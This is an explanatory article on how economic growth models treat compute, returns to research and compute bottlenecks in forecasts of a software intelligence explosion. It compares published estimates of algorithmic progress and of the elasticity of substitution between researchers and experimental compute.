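# Compute assumptions in intelligence explosion models, and how fast language models speed up science and engineering

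## The feedback loop and the quantities used to model it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. Economists and AI researchers study it with growth models, which are sets of equations that relate research effort, ideas and machines. Many of the differences between these models concern compute, the amount of computation available. Compute depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A thousand chips running for thirty days supply as much compute as two thousand of the same chips running for fifteen.

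### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

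The argument assumes something about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody had a reason to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary intellect were possible, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had supposed that a "small percentage increase in cost" would raise a machine from the latent intelligence of a baby to that of the baby Newton. Both figures are guesses. If they are right, improvement near the top of the scale is cheap and the explosion follows easily. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a similar premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham,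 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

That premise can fail because ideas get harder to find. Suppose a new machine is twice as good at design as its maker, but the next improvement is three times as hard. If the last improvement took twelve months, the next takes eighteen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a similar pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

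Research also needs inputs other than thought. A researcher with an idea for a new training method has to test it on chips and wait for the result. Good estimated that an artificial copy of all of a man's neurons would cost ten dollars per neuron, or about a hundred billion dollars, and he imagined a machine that improves itself "by acquiring new equipment". But in his account of the explosion, he did not say where the equipment would come from or how quickly it would arrive, and much of the present debate is about those questions.

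### Once round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, model a feedback loop that begins with research effort, which improves algorithms. They measure this improvement by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For example, they report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

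Compute first enters the loop here, because researchers need it to test their ideas. The compute used for these tests is called experimental compute, and it includes trial training runs whose models the developer never releases. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

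The other 10% went to final training runs. This training compute is the second place where compute enters the loop. Better algorithms and more training compute both make models more capable, and modellers usually combine them into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that trains with three times the physical compute, on algorithms twice as efficient, has six times the effective compute. Multiplying the two assumes that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one, but some measurements of real algorithms cast doubt on that.

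More capable models then add to research effort, which closes the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways this happens. A more capable model can take over research tasks that only people could do. A more efficient model needs less compute for the tasks AI already performs, so the same chips produce more research. In Tadepalli's model, a software-driven explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

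The third entry point is inference compute, which runs trained models, here mainly the automated researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Neither OpenAI nor its competitors publish what they spend on this inference.

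The fourth place is the chip supply. Capable models bring in revenue and investment, which can buy chips for any of the three uses above. Epoch AI estimates that global AI computing capacity has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, observe that developers can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Many modelers therefore hold the stock of chips fixed to test whether better software would be enough. They do this to isolate one part of the loop and are not predicting that chip production will stop.

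Even the software route takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay in the loop between a gain in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity. Training is one source of this delay, and Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. A loop that needs a new run for every cycle cannot go faster than that. Developers may avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, but nobody knows how far that can go.

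Most accounts include two further limits. Models need data to learn from, and some research tasks may remain hard to automate long after AI systems have taken over the rest. If those tasks are essential, research can go only as fast as people can do them.

### Elasticities and scales of capability

Economists use elasticities to measure how strong the loop is. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of researchers, then 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more research, and twice as many researchers produce about 41% more.

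Elasticities multiply along a chain. With invented numbers, if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the flow of new algorithmic improvements by 0.3%, then a 1% gain in efficiency raises that flow by 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues add to this product the direct effect of past progress on new progress, which reflects whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The growth rate rises by itself only if the total exceeds one.

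Capability is hard to include in such a chain because it has no natural unit. One of the two scales in common use is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself might finish them in five minutes.

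The other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The twenty points between those two models would therefore correspond to about four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase in the time horizon.

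Percentage changes in an ECI score are therefore meaningless, but an elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes. To solve this, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of ECI, so each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor. For small changes, the elasticity of research effort to capability is then the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. An elasticity of 0.1 means roughly 10% more effective research per point. Their regression of ECI on training compute implies that doubling compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points.

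### Four claims under one name

Writers on this subject use its terms inconsistently. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement and concluded that the usual terms conflate "fundamentally different ambitions". In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham count Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help to make better models. Others apply it only when the feedback is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, though Cunningham records that Clark has also described a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI laboratories.

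Whitfill, Cunningham and their co-authors stopped using the phrase as a technical term and defined narrower terms instead. The table lists four claims that their definitions distinguish. The doubling times are invented to illustrate what each claim would allow.

| Claim | What has to be true | Months per successive doubling of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Some of what AI systems produce today goes into making the next ones | Can lengthen: 12, 15, 19, … |
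| Full automation of AI research | AI can do the work of human researchers at least as well, at equal cost | Can lengthen or shorten |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up with no growth in chips, people or other outside inputs | Shorten: 12, 6, 4, 3, … |
| Growth to infinity in finite time | The doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite | Shorten faster: 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … |

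The claim that feedback exists is the weakest one, and hardly anyone disputes it. Engineers have long used software running on computer chips to design better chips, without causing an intelligence explosion.

Full automation means that machines can do all of the research, but it doesn't determine how fast progress will be. Good argued that a machine able to design machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, a laboratory staffed entirely by machines would slow down as a human one would. Progress could also accelerate while people still do part of the research, provided the rest of the feedback loop is strong enough. The research that AI could automate may also exceed what it has automated, because regulation or slow adoption may keep humans in jobs that machines could do.

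Self-sustaining acceleration requires a growth rate that keeps rising. Suppose algorithmic efficiency stands at 100 and research adds 10 in a year, a growth rate of 10%. Some years later, efficiency stands at 200, with the same chips and the same people. If research now adds 20 a year, growth is still 10%. If it adds 15, growth has slowed to 7.5%. Growth has accelerated only if research adds more than 20; adding 30, for example, raises the rate to 15%. When better software alone drives this acceleration, on a fixed stock of chips, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's definition also holds human labour fixed.

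The last two rows of the table differ in whether efficiency becomes infinite by a particular date. With doubling times of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, each half the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, so efficiency mathematically becomes infinite. With 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, where the nth doubling takes 12/n months, the times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Growth still gets faster without bound, but efficiency is finite on any given date. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, economists quoted in Cunningham's survey, call the finite case a "Type I" growth explosion and the infinite one "Type II".

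The equations reach infinity because they assume that elasticities never change, but real elasticities can fall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, no researcher, human or artificial, can do more than double its efficiency. Acceleration that depends on such gains is therefore temporary.

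The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies between papers. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for the infinite case. Chan and colleagues define it by pace, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A tenfold speed-up that lasted two years and then died away would meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not Cunningham and colleagues'. An acceleration that sustained itself but took decades to become noticeable would meet neither.

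### Why trials in science and engineering matter

The link from capability to research effort is the worst measured in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues call it the hardest to measure of the three terms in their condition for acceleration, because it requires knowing how skills measured by tests turn into finished research. Surveys and trials give rough estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises the output or speed of human workers. Cases where engineers, mathematicians or chemists have used a language model show which tasks it could do, how difficult those tasks were for a skilled person, and how long the gain took to arrive. Modellers need this information to estimate, respectively, the share of research that AI can take over, the level of capability required, and the delay.

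Trials outside AI research are relevant to how far an acceleration would spread. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, meaning skill at improving algorithms, from broad ones, meaning skill at economically useful work in general. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. An AI agent that changes a training program can run it and quickly see whether it got faster, whereas progress in biology may depend on feedback from the physical world, which Chan and colleagues describe as "slower, noisier, or costlier". Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than one in broad capabilities. They expect it to appear first where a computer can check the answer, perhaps as breakthroughs in mathematics or computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly.

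## The return to research when compute is held fixed

On a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if gains in efficiency add to research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Growth models usually put both effects into one equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, among other fields:

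dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

### The growth equation

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is its rate of change. R is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) only sets the units and doesn't affect whether growth accelerates.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.6, the same doubling raises the rate by only about 52%.

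The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ R^λ A^(−β). If β were zero, a constant staff would produce a constant growth rate forever. At β = 0.5, the same staff produces growth that is 29% slower after A doubles once and 50% slower after it doubles twice, so keeping growth steady requires a growing staff.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work, so R grows in proportion to A. This assumes that the compute needed to run a model falls as fast as the compute needed to train it. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β. Modellers express this condition as a ratio, the return to research r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential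 rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose, using invented values, that β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the last (a factor of 2^(−0.1)). Infinitely many such doublings take about 15 times as long as the first, so if the first takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 15 years. If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The two cases diverge slowly. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about 7.5 years when r is 1.2 and about 14 years when r is 0.8.

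Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers. The chips initially run one system, which writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many systems. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the requirement rises by only half each time, from 2 papers to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and then just over 1, and infinitely many doublings fit within 8 months. The threshold is a requirement that doubles each time.

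Progress can be fast for a while even if it keeps slowing down. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling of efficiency takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an r of 0.7. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has observed a field in which AI does all the research, so estimates of r come from periods when people did it. If efficiency grows at a steady rate while the research staff also grows, the boost from extra staff (λ times the growth rate of R) must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas (β times the growth rate of A). So r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, or the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

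Tadepalli, for example, estimates that the efficiency of running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of frontier laboratories about 2.4-fold. As continuously compounded rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The table sets this beside other estimates, most of which Tadepalli collected. They include two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) and one by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

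| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, compute fixed | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Forethought | AI software, compute growing | – | 1–4 |
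| Forethought | AI software, compute fixed | – | 0.5–2 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it. The rows are not fully independent, because Forethought's estimate and Davidson and Houlden's both rely on Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes possible. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns worsening by 2030. Several of these adjustments are guesses, and together they change r by more than the 0.2 between the final estimate and the threshold.

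Another weakness is the data on inputs. Erdil and colleagues point out that a study of chess engines could count only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, which makes r look smaller. AI has the same problem. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate instead would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Counting experimental compute as a research input along with staff, as Ho and Whitfill do in one version, would lower r to 0.8.

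Even good data on research inputs may not be enough to estimate r. Erdil and colleagues trace the history of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, so a simple ratio of growth rates depends heavily on whether the period includes that jump. Statistical models can allow for jumps, but Erdil and colleagues find that estimates of r change substantially with the kind of random variation the model assumes. They also find that in many practical cases, no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than λ = 0, which would mean that effort makes no difference. Few people believe that about software, so the result mainly shows how poorly the data distinguish between hypotheses.

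### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers also disagree about the numerator, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Published figures range from about 3-fold to 10-fold or more. Tadepalli ran simulations with inputs drawn at random from the published evidence. A software intelligence explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

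The lower figures mostly come from studies that measure how much training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, whose results Tadepalli uses, examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold). For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving every 9 months, or 2.5-fold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only about 1.09-fold a year when they left out improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of training.

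Other studies track the price of running a model of a given quality. In separate work, Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with models that anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated an algorithmic gain of 3.2-fold a year. Raw prices fall much faster. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the amount of text a dollar buys, at equal performance, doubled every 3.6 months, or grew about 10-fold a year. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

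Raw prices also reflect cheaper chips and changes in profit margins, neither of which is an algorithmic improvement. Some of the fall in prices comes from shifting compute from running models to training them. A developer that uses 10 to 100 times more compute in training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run at the same quality.

Estimates also differ in what they count as progress. Studies of training compute leave out gains from later steps, such as fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every six months, or grows 4-fold a year, as a compromise between the training figures and the price figures. Davidson and Houlden start from the same six months but measure software by the research labour it supplies. If an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would, they count it as one doubling of software.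 They estimate that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two such doublings, because it also makes each copy more capable. On their measure, software doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year.

The next table shows the value of r that each rate would imply if research staff grow at 0.86 a year, the figure Tadepalli uses. These values come from simple division and are not published estimates.

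| What the rate measures | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for fixed performance, language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Cost of running a model, cheaper hardware removed | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Compromise between training and price figures | 4-fold | 1.6 |
| Raw price of equal performance | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| Software in equally useful AI copies | 16-fold | 3.2 |

The feedback loop depends on how much more research the same chips can do because the software has improved. Raw prices overstate this gain. Training compute at fixed performance probably understates it, since it leaves out what more capable models can newly do. The 16-fold figure is meant to include those capabilities, but it relies on a rough exchange rate between capability and number of copies, which Davidson and Houlden take from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The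 direct measurements therefore support a rate of around 3-fold a year better than 10-fold, though they do not rule out 10-fold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.6-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold, and Tadepalli also uses this estimate.

### A simulation with constant compute

If r is above 1, progress would accelerate, but we can't tell from r alone how fast it would become or when it would stop. Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate both. It begins when an AI developer deploys systems that can do all of its research. They assume that 30 AI copies of equal ability replace each human researcher and that each copy thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. From then on compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

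In their equation, research effort is proportional to L^α C^(1−α), where L is labour and C is experimental compute, and they set α at 0.5. Doubling labour with the same compute then raises research effort by only 41%. Including compute changes the formula for r to λα/β. With their other central values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2. But each doubling now takes only about 3.4% less time than the last, compared with 7% in the illustration above, because the acceleration depends on the difference between λα and β, not their ratio.

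The simulation draws four inputs at random from the ranges in this table.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λα, which sets how much extra labour raises the pace | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold rise in labour because of duplicated work and scarce experiments. The equation gives a speed-up of about 15. Five AI researchers were asked about the speed-up directly in an earlier survey, and their answers implied about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements. They know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

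They report the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Since they attribute half of that progress to growing compute, software alone has to make six years' worth of its usual gains to count as three years of progress. About 60% of the runs make at least three years of progress in one year, and about 20% make at least ten. About 40% make three years of progress within four months, and about 10% make ten years of progress in that time.

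Most of the speed comes from the initial jump, so the 60% is not the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration. An eightfold speed-up in software, with no acceleration afterwards, would produce four years of progress in one. With every input at its median, the doubling time of software in their equations falls only from about 11.4 days to 9.8 days over eight doublings, and then rises again. A run with r below 1 can also pass the three-year mark if it starts fast enough. The chance that r starts above 1 is also about 60%, but that follows directly from the range they chose for r.

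The slowdown comes from the limit Davidson and Houlden place on software efficiency. Without a limit, every run with r above 1 would reach infinite efficiency in finite time. They therefore assume a maximum efficiency and lower r by the same amount each time efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero at the maximum. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the maximum. They acknowledge that r could fall much sooner, or stay high until software is close to the limit.

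Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance by first comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and they suppose that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then reduce training compute by a factor of ten thousand, or between a hundred and a million once they allow for uncertainty. They add four to ten further factors of ten for better data and for learning methods that a brain cannot use, which brings the total to between six and sixteen factors of ten. Measured gains are far smaller. Training efficiency has improved 700-fold since GPT-2, for example, which is just under three factors of ten. They say that their estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

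Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the set-up. In one, developers must retrain models from scratch and use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. This barely alters the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, and the share of runs that fit ten years of progress into one rises from about 20% to about 30%. That version also starts with a higher r, 1.7 at the median, and a more distant ceiling, because it begins before the early systems have used up the easier improvements. They think these inputs, rather than the gradual start, probably explain the increase.

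## Whether researchers can replace compute for experiments

Davidson and Houlden's simulation holds the stock of chips constant and lets more labour raise research effort without limit. A 900-fold rise in labour multiplies effort by 30, and a second 900-fold rise brings effort to 900 times its original level. Sceptics object that research also needs experiments, which require chips. A laboratory that gained a million AI researchers but no chips would have many ideas but no faster way to find out which ones work. The researchers could waste fewer experiments, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow because later discoveries need more experiments than earlier ones.

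Some models assume an answer. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress follows investment in compute, and note that this rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Tadepalli's model covers only the replacement of human labour by AI labour and leaves out limits on experiments.

### The ceiling on research speed

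Economists study such limits with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For AI research, it combines experimental compute C and labour L into research effort R:

R = [(1−α) C^ρ + α L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily labour replaces compute. Many economists instead report the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ. For example, when σ is 0.5, ρ is −1.

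Suppose C is 1, α is 0.5 and L starts at 1, so R also starts at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so R can't rise above 0.5^(1/ρ), however much labour is added. This ceiling is about 6 at ρ = −0.4 and 32 at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 the function becomes L^α C^(1−α), the Cobb-Douglas form that Davidson and Houlden use, and R has no ceiling. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting value.

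| ρ | σ | 900 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 316 | No ceiling |

Once effort reaches its ceiling, progress starts to slow again because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose effort is stuck at 5.7 times its starting level, researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and β is 0.5. Efficiency at first grows 5.7 times as fast as before automation, but after it has doubled five times, its growth rate is back to the pre-automation level.

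Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), quotes researchers at Epoch AI who argue for a low ceiling. They know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but point out that inputs elsewhere in the economy often complement each other. Oberfield and Raval (2014), for instance, put σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch's researchers argue that at this value an acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell how they reached the tenfold figure, but it follows if β is 1, because efficiency then has to grow only 5.7-fold to cancel a 5.7-fold rise in effort. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings between about 2 and 100.

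### Estimating σ from laboratories' budgets

Estimates of σ from factories may not apply well to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu first worked out the condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies: λ must exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts for less, and αλ must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as research goes on. They consider this implausible because a fixed staff of human researchers could then also set off an explosion.

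Their method relies on prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher. If the relative price of labour doubles and the company responds by doubling its compute per researcher, σ is 1. A stronger response means a higher σ. The equation they fit is

ln(C/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of compute. They have 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, and they allow for permanent differences between laboratories.

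With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Taken literally, this means that if labour doubled in price relative to compute, a laboratory would use about six times as much compute per researcher. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, and a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research output as labour grows.

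They also estimated a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They calculated how many of these a laboratory can run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more near-frontier experiments.

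Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when they treat compute and researchers as substitutes. But the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured in near-frontier experiments, laboratories spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as buyers do when they cannot easily replace it.

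Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

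They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the raw-compute estimate does not always stay above the threshold of σ = 1. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate to 0.89, which with equal weights implies a ceiling of about 325. In the sample from 2020 onwards, the standard error is 0.67, so an estimate of 1.49 is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

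The near-frontier estimate has a deeper problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio throughout. The number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute, is therefore the same for every laboratory in every year, and all the variation in experiments per researcher comes from staff numbers. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

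The other data are rough too. The staff counts include people in operations and product teams, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The model also treats all researchers as equally able. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

A one-to-three ratio of experiment compute to training compute is far too low if training means only the final runs, which took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on that compute at about $5 billion. OpenAI classed $3 billion of this as training and an estimated $2 billion as research, but nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two.

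Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from these documents that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Across the three companies, other work cost between three and nine times as much as final training. That work includes producing synthetic training data as well as testing ideas. Chips also stand idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the money spent.

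The spending does not show whether labour could have replaced some of those experiments. Companies with little compute are an imperfect test of this. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, but a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. According to Anthropic, for example, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. An AI researcher at the frontier could not learn from a leader in this way.

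Spending can still give a rough idea of how much compute contributes to research. In a competitive market, a company buys compute and labour until the last dollar spent on each brings the same return. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, compute's share of spending then equals its elasticity in research. Ho and Whitfill start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute's share at 59%. The share rises to about 75% when they count only research staff but include stock pay and a wider range of research spending. They settle on two thirds for compute, which leaves one third for labour.

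That share changes the earlier example in which λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and r is 1.2. With experimental compute fixed, research effort grows only a third as fast as labour in percentage terms, so r falls to 0.4. Each doubling of efficiency now takes 23% longer than the last, instead of 7% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 30 years instead of 7.5. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to their own central estimates of r, which all then fall below 1. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

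Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 needs a smaller correction because it already gives compute half the weight. Raising that weight to two thirds lowers the estimate to 0.8. The weight could be even higher. If all of the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final training runs counts as experimental compute, compute makes up 87% of the combined total with $700 million of salaries. Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from other spending at Anthropic, so the two-thirds figure depends heavily on one company in one year.

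### Cheaper experiments

All of these corrections treat both the number of chips and the number of experiments as fixed. Davidson argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Forethought points out that past algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

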